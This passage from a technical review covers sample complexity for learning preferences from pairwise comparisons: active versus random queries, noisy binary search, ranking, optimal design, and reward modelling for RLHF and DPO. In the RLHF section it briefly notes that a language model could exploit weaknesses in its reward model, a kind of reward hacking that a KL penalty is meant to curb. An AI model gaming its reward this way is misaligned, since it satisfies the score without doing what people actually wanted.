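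Hanneke and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a common approach can fail. The approach is to predict yes or no for every draft and then pick one with a predicted yes, but the learner cannot predict the officer's limit on a new request. The paper leaves open whether learning a numerical score would work in general. A pessimistic learner succeeds in this example, but the paper gives another, with an alignment dimension of only 1, in which such a learner rejects every draft.

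The general method learns the comparison rule and then uses it to compare every pair of drafts. Suppose b of the drafts are unacceptable. If the learned rule is right about every pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable draft, each acceptable draft wins at least b comparisons and each unacceptable draft wins at most b − 1, so the draft with the most wins is acceptable.

The tournament requires very accurate comparisons. If each draft has a 20% chance of being acceptable and ε = 0.05, it needs 19 drafts to be confident that at least one is acceptable, and these form 171 pairs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training requests is on the order of k²(D + log(1/δ))/ε, where k is the number of drafts (so k² is 361 here) and D is the alignment dimension. Hanneke and colleagues don't know whether this is the best possible rate, and their theory doesn't yet cover graded preferences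 or an officer who makes mistakes.

### Theories of choice in economics

The economists Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, study which theories of preference a learner can fit to a finite number of choices between bets. The bets' payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world, such as tomorrow's weather. Under expected utility theory, a person gives each state a probability and prefers the bet with the higher average payoff. This is a linear utility in which the payoffs are the features and the probabilities are the weights. Its VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the number of error-free choices between randomly drawn bets needed to learn it.

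*Choquet expected utility* is one of two other theories that describe people who dislike bets with unknown odds. It replaces the probabilities with a weight for every set of states, and these weights need not add up as probabilities do. Its VC dimension grows exponentially with the number of states, from at least 252 with ten states to more than 180,000 with twenty, so learning such a preference soon becomes impractical.

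*Max–min expected utility* describes someone who considers a range of probability estimates and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across them. With three or more states, this model has infinite VC dimension, so no finite number of randomly drawn comparisons is enough to learn these preferences for every distribution of pairs.

With three states, each probability estimate is a point in a triangle, and the person's estimates form a convex region. She prefers a bet to a sure sum only if the whole region lies on one side of a line. Points on a circle can be corners of the region, and for each point there is a line that cuts off that corner alone. The region can have any combination of these corners, so any pattern of choices is possible and the VC dimension is infinite. The same difficulty arose with the strict officer who accepted one stretch of a curve. Basu and Echenique note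 that limiting the number of corners makes the VC dimension finite.

While these results concern prediction, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study how to recover the preference itself from someone who makes mistakes but is more likely than not to pick the better option in any pair. Their learner outputs the preference that contradicts the fewest answers and needs no model of the noise. Zhang and Conitzer use a similar approach for panels.

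Chambers and colleagues prove that this method converges to the true preference under three main conditions. The options must be random draws that can fall anywhere in the space of options, which excludes an agent who shows only pairs where one flat is better on every feature. Every preference in the class must be *locally strict*, meaning that close to any two options the person considers equally good, there are two others where she prefers one to the other. The class must also contain the limit of any convergent sequence of its preferences. Otherwise, a very flexible class may fit every answer so far with preferences that approach complete indifference. *Recovering utility* (2023) shows that a utility function can also be approximated from finitely many choices if people always prefer more to less.

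Learning is slower without a noise model. For lotteries over d prizes, when answers lean towards the better option in proportion to the utility difference, Chambers and colleagues show that the number of answers needed is at most a multiple of log(1/δ)/ε^(8(d−1)+4), where ε is the distance between the estimated and true utilities. With three prizes the exponent is 20, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about a million.

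Their more general theorem appears to give a much smaller number. If a set of utilities is at distance ε from the true one, the two disagree on roughly a fraction ε of random pairs, and the answers to those pairs favour the truly better option by roughly ε. The true utilities therefore contradict a smaller fraction of the answers, by a margin of order ε², and detecting this margin takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ answers. Halving the error takes 16 times as many answers, but only four times as many for a Bradley–Terry fit. The advantage is that a tenant who answers one question in ten at random would not bias the estimate, as long as the agent's pairs include trade-offs, because she would still pick the better flat more often than not.

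## How many questions are needed when the learner chooses the pairs?

A letting agent who describes imaginary flats can offer a tenant any trade-off, including those that would reveal the tenant's weights but may not exist among flats on the market. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner with this freedom can recover the weights, whether the tenant never errs or answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The learner needs very few questions if the tenant never errs, but so many under the Bradley–Terry model that random pairs can be the better choice.

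### Halving the range of possible weights

Suppose the agent rates flats from 0 to 1 on five features: cheapness, size, light, quiet and closeness to work. The tenant's weights on these features are non-negative and add up to 1. To test whether the weight on cheapness, w₁, is above some value c, the agent describes two flats. The first scores 1 − c higher on cheapness, and the second scores c higher on each of the other four features. The first flat's advantage in utility is (1 − c)w₁ − c(1 − w₁), which simplifies to w₁ − c, so the tenant picks the first flat exactly when w₁ exceeds c.

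If w₁ is 0.30, she picks the second flat when c is 0.5. The agent tries 0.25 next, and she picks the first. She then picks the second flat at 0.375 and at 0.3125, and the first at 0.28125. These five answers narrow w₁ to between 0.281 and 0.313.

The weights add up to 1, so the algorithm repeats this search in d − 1 perpendicular directions, where d is the number of features. After cheapness, the agent can search for the weight of size relative to light, quiet and closeness, then light relative to quiet and closeness, then quiet relative to closeness. The searches enclose the true weights in a small box, and the learner outputs its centre. If each side is at most 2ε/√(d − 1), even the corners are within ε of the centre.

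With d = 5 and ε = 0.05, each side must be at most 2 × 0.05/√4 = 0.05. The set of allowed weights is at most √2, or 1.41, wide in any direction. Five halvings reduce this to 0.044, so four directions take 4 × 5 = 20 questions. Cutting ε to 0.005 raises the total to at most 36. In general, the number of questions is O(d log(√d/ε)).

No other way of choosing yes/no questions could do much better. After q answers, a learner can give at most 2^q different outputs, and each output is accurate enough for only about one in 3,000 of the allowed sets of weights. Any method therefore needs at least 12 questions in this example.

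The pairs don't have to split the range exactly in half either. If each cut misses the middle by up to a tenth of the range's current width, an answer still removes at least two fifths of the range, and the total rises from 20 questions to 28.

### A related method from marketing

Market researchers have used similar searches since the early 2000s. In the polyhedral method, developed by Toubia and others, the learner tracks the set of weights that fit the answers so far, then picks a pair of products whose comparison splits that set roughly in half across its longest direction.

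Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that this works well in practice but has no guarantee. Successive cuts can be almost parallel, which makes the region thin but leaves it long. In their version, the learner makes d − 1 perpendicular cuts through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the region, then finds the smallest ball around the remaining region. Each round multiplies the ball's radius by at most √(1 − 1/(d − 1)), which is about 0.87 with five features (d = 5).

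For ε = 0.05, 100 questions are guaranteed to be enough if we measure error on the first four weights. The bound grows roughly as d² log(1/ε), faster than the bound for a box with fixed directions. The method may need fewer questions than the bound, since it converged about as fast as the original polyhedral method in the experiments.

Wei and colleagues also allow negative weights. A firm designing a product may only need to know whether a customer wants more or less of each feature. The search can then stop sooner if the customer cares strongly about every feature, but a single weight close to zero is enough to prolong it.

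Many pairs test the same thing, because only the difference between the two options matters. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing ratings that are easy to compare and giving both options as many zero ratings as possible, so that their utilities are easier to work out. For example, comparing products rated (5, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4) tests the same thing as comparing products rated (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) and (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). The first pair is easier to compare, although the second may look more realistic.

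### Repeating questions when answers are noisy

A binary search moves towards a tie, where a Bradley–Terry tenant's answers are least reliable. Ge and colleagues' learner therefore asks each question T times and follows the majority. If the answers split almost evenly, the learner concludes that the true weights are close to the cut and moves on to the next direction.

The number of repetitions depends on how often the tenant is right when the weights are ε/√(d − 1) from the cut. In the example this distance is 0.05/2 = 0.025, so she is right with probability

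p₀ = 1/(1 + e^(−0.025)) = 0.50625.

According to the proof, it is enough to repeat each question

T = 4 ln(1/(1 − r)) / (p₀ − 1/2)²

times, where r is the probability with which each majority has to be right. For all 20 majorities to be right with probability 0.95, r must be 0.95^(1/20), or 0.99744, and the logarithm is 5.97. Since (p₀ − 1/2)² is 0.0000391, T is about 102,400 × 5.97, or 611,000. Twenty questions then take 20 × 611,000 answers, which is about 12 million.

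The theorem as stated gives the number of answers as O(log(1/δ)/(p₀ − 1/2)²), which is roughly the number of times a single question is repeated. It omits the number of different questions, d log(√d/ε), which the proof includes and which accounts for the factor of 20 here.

The total of 12 million is partly due to cautious constants. Hoeffding's inequality allows a tighter bound than the one in the proof, which would nearly halve the total. The total is also large because the tenant is very indecisive. Her utilities lie between 0 and 1, so she would choose a flat with full marks on everything over one with no marks only 73% of the time. If all her utilities were ten times as large, she would make that choice 99.995% of the time and the bound would fall to about 120,000.

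The agent could also exaggerate the differences between the flats. Doubling every difference still tests the same weights but doubles the gap in utility, so only about a quarter as many repetitions are needed. With five features rated from 0 to 1, exaggeration can reduce the total at most fivefold, to 2.4 million. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people also answer unreliably when two options have too little in common. If so, the options in the best pairs differ only moderately.

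No one will answer the same question 611,000 times, and there are better designs than repetition. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, a 2026 paper, gives a guarantee for one under the Bradley–Terry model. But repetition isn't the main reason so many answers are needed. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies the search in a single direction. The learner has to find, among n positions, one where the chance of a "yes" is within t of 50%. Earlier work had shown that any method needs on the order of log n/t² answers to do this.

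Gretta and Price avoid repetition by keeping a probability for each position and always asking about the median of that distribution. With a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many answers as their method. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't remove the factor of 1/t².

### What the advantage over random pairs depends on

For small ε, p₀ − 1/2 is about ε/(4√(d − 1)), so the number of repetitions grows as d/ε². Multiplying by the number of different questions gives a total of about d² log(√d/ε)/ε², ignoring the dependence on δ. By the bound in the previous section, maximum likelihood needs only about d/ε² random pairs if they vary enough in every direction.

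In the example, suppose that each feature of the flats on the market is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The usual large-sample approximation for maximum likelihood then gives a requirement of about 90,000 random pairs, compared with 12 million answers to chosen questions for the same accuracy and confidence.

Ge and colleagues conclude instead that their bound is much better than the one for maximum likelihood. They give the maximum-likelihood rate as 1/ε, although the inequality they cite implies 1/ε². They also replace 1/(p₀ − 1/2)², which is about 25,600 in the example, with an expression that never exceeds 1. Their weaker claim, that the number of answers grows only as a power of d and 1/ε, is still correct.

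A learner that chooses its pairs can do at least as well as one given random pairs, because it could choose them at random. The repeated questions are wasteful because the learner uses only the majority answer. Maximum likelihood also uses how often each flat won, which shows how strong the preference is.

In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak showed how noise limits the benefit of choosing questions. If answers remain clearly better than chance up to the boundary, finding a threshold on a line takes on the order of log(1/ε) chosen questions, as it does without errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing questions still helps, but the reduction in the number of questions is no longer exponential.

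The table applies these rates to a tenant who weighs two features, where the learner is looking for a single exchange rate. ε is the distance between the estimated and true exchange rates, and the random pairs offer exchange rates spread evenly over the possible range. The last row comes from maximum likelihood, and the others follow from the results of Castro and Nowak. The table omits constants.

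| Tenant's answers | Chosen pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, or an error rate that stays well below 50% | log(1/ε) | 1/ε |
| Errors approach 50% near ties, and the learner doesn't know the noise curve | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Bradley–Terry errors, and the learner knows the noise curve | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

Choosing pairs therefore gives an exponential advantage only if people answer reliably even when options are nearly tied. Otherwise, the advantage depends on how varied the available flats are. If the flats on the market hardly vary in some direction, random pairs give almost no information about preferences in that direction, and an agent that can invent flats to compare may save a very large number of questions. If the market is varied and the noise model is right, choosing pairs reduces the number of questions by at most a constant factor for a given number of features.

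Majority voting does have an advantage when the noise model is wrong. If a tenant answers one question in ten at random, the maximum-likelihood estimate is biased, but the answer she gives most often to each question is still correct, and the learner needs only about 23% more repetitions to identify it.

### Ranking a list without features

Sometimes the goal is to rank a fixed list of options instead of finding weights. If nothing is known about 100 flats, they can be in any of 100! orders, so a learner needs at least 525 comparisons to rank them. A standard sorting method needs at most 573. It inserts the flats one at a time, using binary search to find each one's place among those already ranked. In general, sorting n items takes about n log₂ n comparisons, out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs (4,950 for 100 flats).

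A learner that gets random pairs needs many more questions. If two flats are neighbours in the ranking, only a direct comparison can show which is better, because swapping them changes no other answer. The learner therefore needs to see all 99 pairs of neighbours, and with random draws it sees the last of these only after seeing nearly all the possible pairs.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language model replies. Ranking K replies takes on the order of K log K chosen comparisons, but drawing random pairs until every pair has appeared takes on the order of K² log K draws. For ten replies, that is at most 25 comparisons against about 198 draws on average. However, a learner that sorts the replies needs each answer before it can choose the next question, so it can't send annotators a whole batch at once. Sorting also requires reliable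 answers that don't contradict each other.

A tenant who only wants the best of 100 flats can find it with a knockout tournament of 99 comparisons, without ranking the rest. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) simulates a method that updates its ranking after every answer, then asks about the first pair in that order that it hasn't yet compared. Updating helped most when there were many options and few questions were allowed.

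### Ranking a list with features

Assuming that preferences depend on items' known features rules out most rankings. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) assume that each item has a known position in d dimensions and that a person prefers items closer to an ideal point, which the learner doesn't know. For example, a tenant might have an ideal size of flat and an ideal distance from the centre of town. Linear utilities are a special case in which the ideal point is infinitely far away.

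Each comparison shows which of two flats is closer to the ideal, so it places the ideal point on one side of a line. The lines for all possible pairs divide the plane into cells, and every point in a cell gives the same ranking. With two dimensions and 100 flats, there are about 12 million cells, whereas the number of possible orderings without this geometry is 100!, which has 158 digits. The minimum number of comparisons needed to identify the ranking therefore falls from 525 to 24. For n flats in d dimensions, the number of rankings grows as n^(2d), so the minimum is about 2d log₂ n.

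The algorithm adds the flats in random order. It asks the tenant to compare two flats only if her earlier answers don't already determine their order, much as CAL does with labels. When k flats have been ranked, the chance that it must ask her to compare a new flat with any given one of them is on the order of d/k². There are k such comparisons, so the new flat needs about d/k questions, and the total over all the flats is on the order of d log n. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions.

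This result is an average over all possible rankings, treated as equally likely. If the flats lie along the strict officer's curve, some tenants' ideal points are in a cell with n − 1 sides, and the learner has to ask about every side, which takes 99 questions for 100 flats.

A learner that picks pairs at random does badly even with features. The cell that contains the ideal point has at least d sides, and the learner can't be sure of the ranking unless it happens to ask about all of them. With two dimensions and 100 flats, it must ask about at least 4,825 of the 4,950 pairs to have a 95% chance of success.

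Random pairs fail so badly because the ranking has to be exact. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2012) shows that, even without features, about n log n/μ² random comparisons are enough for a roughly correct ranking. Here μ is the number of contradictions allowed beyond those of the best ranking, as a fraction of n². Flats may then be on the order of μn places from their best positions on average. To keep them within a few places for any length of list, μ must shrink as 1/n, and the bound then exceeds the number of pairs.

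### When the answers contradict each other

Jamieson and Nowak also allow for mistakes. If each answer is wrong with probability at most p, and repeated answers are independent, the learner can take a majority vote on every pair whose order is still undetermined. This takes on the order of d log²(n/δ)/(1 − 2p)² answers. The repeated answers could come from a group of people who share the same ranking and each answer once. The bound assumes that p stays below 50% by a fixed amount, which again excludes Bradley–Terry tenants comparing nearly tied flats.

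A tenant who is asked the same question again may repeat the same mistake. To decide between flats A and B, the learner can instead compare each with other flats. If the tenant prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A over B. Flats close together in the ranking have few others between them, so the learner can't reliably determine their order. It can still produce an approximately correct ranking with on the order of d log² n questions.

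Jamieson and Nowak tested this method on people's judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were. The learner placed the signals on a two-dimensional map and ranked them by their similarity to a given signal. It used 14.5% of the possible comparisons, and its rankings did not match 31% of the human judgments. Distances on the map did not match 23% of the judgments, so most of the mismatch came from the map rather than from asking fewer questions.

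Ailon assumes nothing about features or about why answers conflict. A tenant might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would repeat those answers if asked again. No ranking can agree with all three, so the algorithm tries to contradict as few of her preferences as possible, counting every pair in the list. For n items, it finds a ranking with at most about 1 + ε times the smallest possible number of contradictions, using on the order of n log⁵n/ε⁶ chosen comparisons.

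The algorithm starts from a rough ranking and moves single items when a sample of comparisons shows that the move would remove enough contradictions. It then splits the list into an upper and a lower part and repeats this process on each. It stops splitting a part when the answers within it are so inconsistent that every order would contradict many of them. A random sample of pairs is good enough there, because a few extra contradictions add little to the many that no ranking could avoid.

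The bound shows that the number of questions can grow almost in proportion to the length of the list, but it is too large to be useful for ordinary lists. Even with ε = 0.5, and ignoring constants, it is smaller than the total number of pairs only for lists of about 400 million items or more. The algorithm's initial rough ranking is more practical. It comes from quicksort, which picks a random item, compares all the others with it, and then sorts the items above and below it in the same way. For 100 flats this takes about 650 comparisons on average, and the expected number of contradictions is at most three times the minimum.

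## Which comparisons are worth asking for when answers are noisy?

A learner can fit one model of a person's utility to all the answers, instead of taking majority votes on repeated questions, and use that model to decide which pair to ask about next. Choosing pairs well matters a lot to developers of language models, because they can generate pairs of replies at almost no cost but must pay people to compare them.

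### How language models learn from comparisons

A language model starts by learning to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages that usually follow. First, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and fit a *reward model*, which scores replies so that preferred ones tend to score higher. Finally, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring replies. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour, since it could otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

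The reward model is often a linear utility, meaning a weighted sum of features. The language model computes these features from each prompt and reply, and in Mistral 7B there are 4,096 of them. Developers usually train the whole network along with the weights, so the features change too.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) merges the last two stages. It divides the probability the model now gives a reply by the probability it gave that reply before this training, and uses the logarithm of this ratio, times a constant, as the reply's reward. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons then trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

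### How much one answer reveals

The *Fisher information* of a comparison measures how much its answer helps to pin down the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model it equals

p(1 − p) · z zᵀ,

where z lists the feature differences between the two options and p is the probability that the person picks the first. The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the bound for random pairs, falls from 0.25 for a toss-up to 0.02 when p is 98%, so an answer that the learner could have predicted counts for little. The matrix z zᵀ contains the products of all pairs of feature differences. It grows with the size of the differences, and its entries are zero for any feature on which the options are equal. Information from separate answers adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights.

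The two factors can conflict. Suppose two flats differ only in size, and each extra 10 m² is worth 1 unit of utility to the tenant. If the flats differ by 1 m², her choice is almost a toss-up and gives 0.0025 units of information about her weight on size. A difference of 10 m² gives 0.20. The information peaks at 0.44 when the difference is 24 m² and she picks the larger flat 92% of the time, so the best question for measuring the strength of a preference is one whose answer the learner can usually guess. At 50 m² the information falls to 0.17, because she almost always picks the larger flat.

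*Optimal experimental design* is the branch of statistics that studies how often to ask each possible question when the total number of questions is fixed. A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of the total information, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest variance among the estimated utility differences for all pairs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria are equivalent when all answers are equally noisy. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this result to replace the G-optimal problem, which is awkward to solve directly, with the D-optimal one. The theorem also gives the smallest value that the largest variance can take. As *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, with d features and n questions this value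 is d/n times a constant for the noise in each answer.

Random questions are already D-optimal, and so achieve this minimum, if the feature differences in the pool are all equally large and spread evenly over every direction. Design helps when the pool is lopsided. Suppose 99 of 100 pairs of flats differ only in rent, and one pair differs only in size. A learner that picks pairs at random asks about size once in every hundred questions. With the D-optimal design, it asks about size half the time, so it can measure the weight on size equally well with a fiftieth as many questions.

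For comparisons, p depends on the weights, so the learner has to design its questions using its current estimate of them. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how well this works when the reward model is a deep network. Many methods skip the design and ask about the pair on which the current model is most uncertain. They measure uncertainty by, for example, the variance of the estimated utility difference or how unpredictable the answer is.

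### Questions about preferences that are already settled

D-optimal and G-optimal designs select comparisons based on how uncertain each estimate is, without using its value. Zhao and Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this wastes questions when the goal is to predict which option a person prefers.

Suppose the learner is confident that the tenant's utility for flat A exceeds her utility for flat B by between 0.5 and 2.5. For flats C and D, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The learner already knows that she prefers A to B, because the whole first interval is above zero, but it can't yet tell whether she prefers C or D, because the second interval includes zero. A learner that targets the widest interval would still ask about A and B.

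Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. For C and D this amount is 0.1, the distance from zero to the interval's nearer end. For A and B it is −0.5, because the interval already excludes zero. The amount equals half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated difference. The rule therefore combines a preference for wide intervals with *uncertainty sampling*, a common method that picks the pair closest to an estimated tie.

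They calculate the saving in a simple case with d pairs. Each pair differs only in its own feature, so an answer about one pair reveals nothing about the others. The utility difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a smaller number ε (here not an error rate). The number of answers needed to order a pair correctly is proportional to one over the square of its utility difference. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first nine pairs need 1 answer each and the last needs 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

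A learner that always asks about the pair with the widest interval divides its questions almost evenly. By the time it has settled the near-tie, it has asked about every pair roughly 100 times, for a total of d/ε² = 1,000 questions. The greedy rule stops asking about an easy pair once its interval excludes zero, so it needs only about d + 1/ε² = 110 questions. With the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, the totals are about 700,000 for the widest-interval rule and 64,000 for the greedy rule.

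The saving depends on near-ties being rare. If five of the ten pairs had a utility difference of 0.1, the greedy rule would need about 505 questions instead of 1,000, and if all ten did, it would save nothing. Even with a single near-tie, the formulas differ by at most a factor of d, however small ε is.

### The difficulty of a particular problem

Usually pairs have features in common, so an answer about one pair also narrows the intervals for others. For this general case, Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty of a problem by

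ρ* = min over λ of max over z of V_λ(z) / (w·z)².

Here λ is the share of questions each pair receives, V_λ(z) is the per-question variance of the estimated utility difference for pair z, and w·z is the true difference. A G-optimal design minimises the largest V_λ(z) without dividing by the squared difference. Dividing by it lets the learner tolerate a wide interval when the person's preference is strong. In the example above, ρ* is about 110, up to constants.

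The design that achieves ρ* depends on the true weights, so Zhao and Jun give an algorithm that approaches it in rounds. The learner first estimates the weights with a G-optimal design. In each later round, it aims for twice the precision of the round before, uses the latest estimate to choose its questions, and then drops the pairs whose order is clear. When no pairs remain, the learner asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits its final model to the new answers alone. It can't reuse the old answers because the confidence intervals are valid only if the questions were chosen independently of the answers used in the fit.

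The number of questions is on the order of ρ* + d², ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on how decisive the person is. The smallest utility difference affects only ρ* and the logarithms. Zhao and Jun contrast this with several earlier guarantees, which typically limit the error after n questions to the order of d/√n, however hard the problem is. The constants make the new bound too large for planning how many questions to ask. With ten features, a pool of 100 pairs and utility differences of up to 1, it requires about three million answers for the first estimate alone.

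Zhao and Jun also prove that a learner needs at least 8κρ* ln(1/(2.4δ)) answers on average, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest utility difference in the pool. The factor 8κ is 1.6 if that difference is 1, and 0.14 if it is 4. The learner needs this many because, however it divides its questions, some other set of weights reverses at least one preference while changing people's answers only slightly, and it must ask enough questions to rule those weights out. This lower bound matches the ρ* term in the upper bound up to logarithms and a constant that depends on how decisive people are, but it doesn't show whether the d² term is necessary.

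Whether a near-tie deserves 100 of 110 questions depends on the learner's purpose. The person loses only 0.1 units of utility if the learner orders that pair wrongly, so a designer who cares about utility could leave the order unsettled. Some earlier work measures error by the utility lost when the learner picks the wrong reply as the best. Zhao and Jun object that this measure ignores the rest of the ranking. If a prompt has three replies, a reward model that finds the best one but ranks the other two in the wrong order still gets a perfect score.

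A designer may also need the weights themselves, for instance to advise the tenant about flats outside the pool. Then the wide interval for A and B does matter, because although it settles her choice between those two flats, its width means that the learner has an imprecise estimate of some combination of weights that could decide another choice.

### Learning a policy from few comparisons

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as a reply to each prompt. To learn a good policy, the learner has to find the best actions but doesn't have to rank the others.

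*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) bounds the number of questions for this task when utility is linear. In its algorithm, APPO, prompts arrive one at a time. The learner picks a random reply as a baseline and finds the reply that could plausibly beat it by the most. It requests a comparison only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. The bound is on the order of d²/Δ², ignoring logarithms, where Δ is the smallest gap in utility between a best reply and any worse one, over all prompts.

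Each answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about similar pairs, so the learner can meet only about d/Γ² pairs with uncertainty above Γ. When it doesn't ask, its choice falls short of the best reply by at most about √d·Γ. Setting Γ slightly below Δ/√d makes this shortfall smaller than Δ. Only a best reply is that close to the best, so the learner must have picked one. Substituting this Γ into d/Γ² gives the bound of d²/Δ².

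With ten features and Δ = 0.1, the bound is about 10,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms, whether there are a million prompts or a billion. An earlier algorithm's bound was larger by the cube of the number of possible replies, or a thousand times larger with ten replies per prompt. APPO's weakness is that setting the threshold requires knowing Δ, so Ji and colleagues suggest searching over several values. Because Δ is a minimum, a single prompt with two almost equally good replies can also make the bound very large.

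In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show how to convert reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from numerical rewards into ones that learn from comparisons. Asking a person about every trial run could take millions of questions. Learning the whole reward function beforehand avoids this, but the learner would first have to explore every kind of situation that might matter, which can be as hard as the original task.

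The solution is an interface between the algorithm and the people. It stores every reward function compatible with the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a run, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same utility difference between the run and a fixed reference run. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the two runs many times, and the interface uses the noise curve to convert the share of wins into a utility difference.

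The number of human comparisons is on the order of D²/(α²g²), up to logarithms. D measures the complexity of the class of reward functions and is about d for linear utilities, α is the smallest slope of the noise curve, and g is the largest reward error the algorithm can tolerate. The number of trial runs doesn't appear in the formula, so an algorithm that needed a hundred times as many runs would need no extra comparisons if it tolerated the same error.

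People may still have to make more comparisons than there are runs. In a task with 100 states, four actions in each state and ten steps per run, the bounds for a standard algorithm that may lose up to ε in total reward are 400,000/ε² runs and 16 million/(α²ε²) comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Learning through this interface also depends on people making mistakes. Suppose a robot must choose between an action that always ends moderately well and one that is equally likely to end very well or very badly. Error-free comparisons reveal the order of the three outcomes, but not whether the middle one is better than the average of the other two. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if people never err, or if the learner doesn't know the noise curve.

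If the goal is only to predict comparisons, error-free answers make learning faster. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind CAL to robot control. The method samples reward functions that fit every answer so far and selects pairs of motions that these functions rank differently. It needs on the order of θ·d·log(1/ε) comparisons, up to smaller factors, where d is the VC dimension and θ is the disagreement coefficient. This is the same order as for labels. As with CAL, one wrong answer permanently eliminates the true rule, so the paper also gives a version that allows for a set fraction of wrong answers in each batch. It cites a test in which a 10% error rate reduced an existing method's performance by 20%.

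### Tests on language models

Ji and colleagues also tested a practical method, ADPO, on a version of Mistral 7B trained only by imitation. The data were 62,000 prompts, each with two replies and a stored preference label. During DPO training, ADPO looks up the label only when the model's own rewards for the two replies are close. Otherwise it uses the model's prediction as the label. The table gives average scores on six standard benchmarks.

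| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO on all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without the model's own labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO outperforms DPO with about half the labels. However, DPO without selection had almost reached its final score after 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels added very little. When ADPO chose its questions but didn't train on the model's own predictions as labels, it used more labels than DPO stopped early and scored slightly lower. The improvement therefore seems to come from training on those predictions rather than from choosing better questions.

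ADPO's advantage over full DPO comes entirely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and full DPO 62.0. None of the six measures whether people prefer the model's replies. The guarantee for APPO doesn't extend to ADPO, and it would be useless at this scale even if it did, because with d = 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, or 270 times the number of labels in the dataset.

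Zhao and Jun's experiments better isolate the effect of how questions are chosen. They froze a small language model, Gemma 2, and trained only the weights of a linear reward on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between replies. With each method, they collected labels in batches of 50, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four active methods. D-optimal design did well at the start but then improved slowly, which Zhao and Jun attribute to its ignoring the labels already collected. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but caught up later.

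The reward models then picked the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models graded the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at three budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The dataset has one fixed label per pair, so these tests don't show what happens when a learner can ask about a near-tie again and get a fresh answer, as the theory assumes.

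Zhao and Jun tested the round-based algorithm in a simulation with 15 features and 100 pairs, 40 of them near-ties. They started it with 75 answers instead of the number in the theorem. After 10,000 and 20,000 answers, it had settled the order of more pairs than any of the five alternatives. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than random choice. It concentrated on the near-ties, which all involved similar combinations of features, so it learned little about the other pairs.

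*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that active selection gave little or no benefit over random selection in *online* DPO, where the model keeps generating new pairs of replies for comparison as it trains. The experiments used two datasets, models with up to 7 billion parameters, and one selection strategy, which picked uncertain prompts and then filtered the pairs of replies by their difference in reward. The paper suggests that these models already contain a lot of knowledge before training on comparisons, and that their replies are varied enough to make selection redundant. The theory of experimental design gives some support for the second reason, since random questions are close to D-optimal when the pool is varied in every direction.

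Noise can have a similar effect. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes a selection method for DPO, predicts that active methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. This may be because people who choose almost at random have small utility differences between all options. The factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information stays between 0.20 and 0.25 for every difference below 1, so predicting these people's answers hardly helps the learner tell a good question from a bad one. The learner can still favour pairs with larger feature differences.

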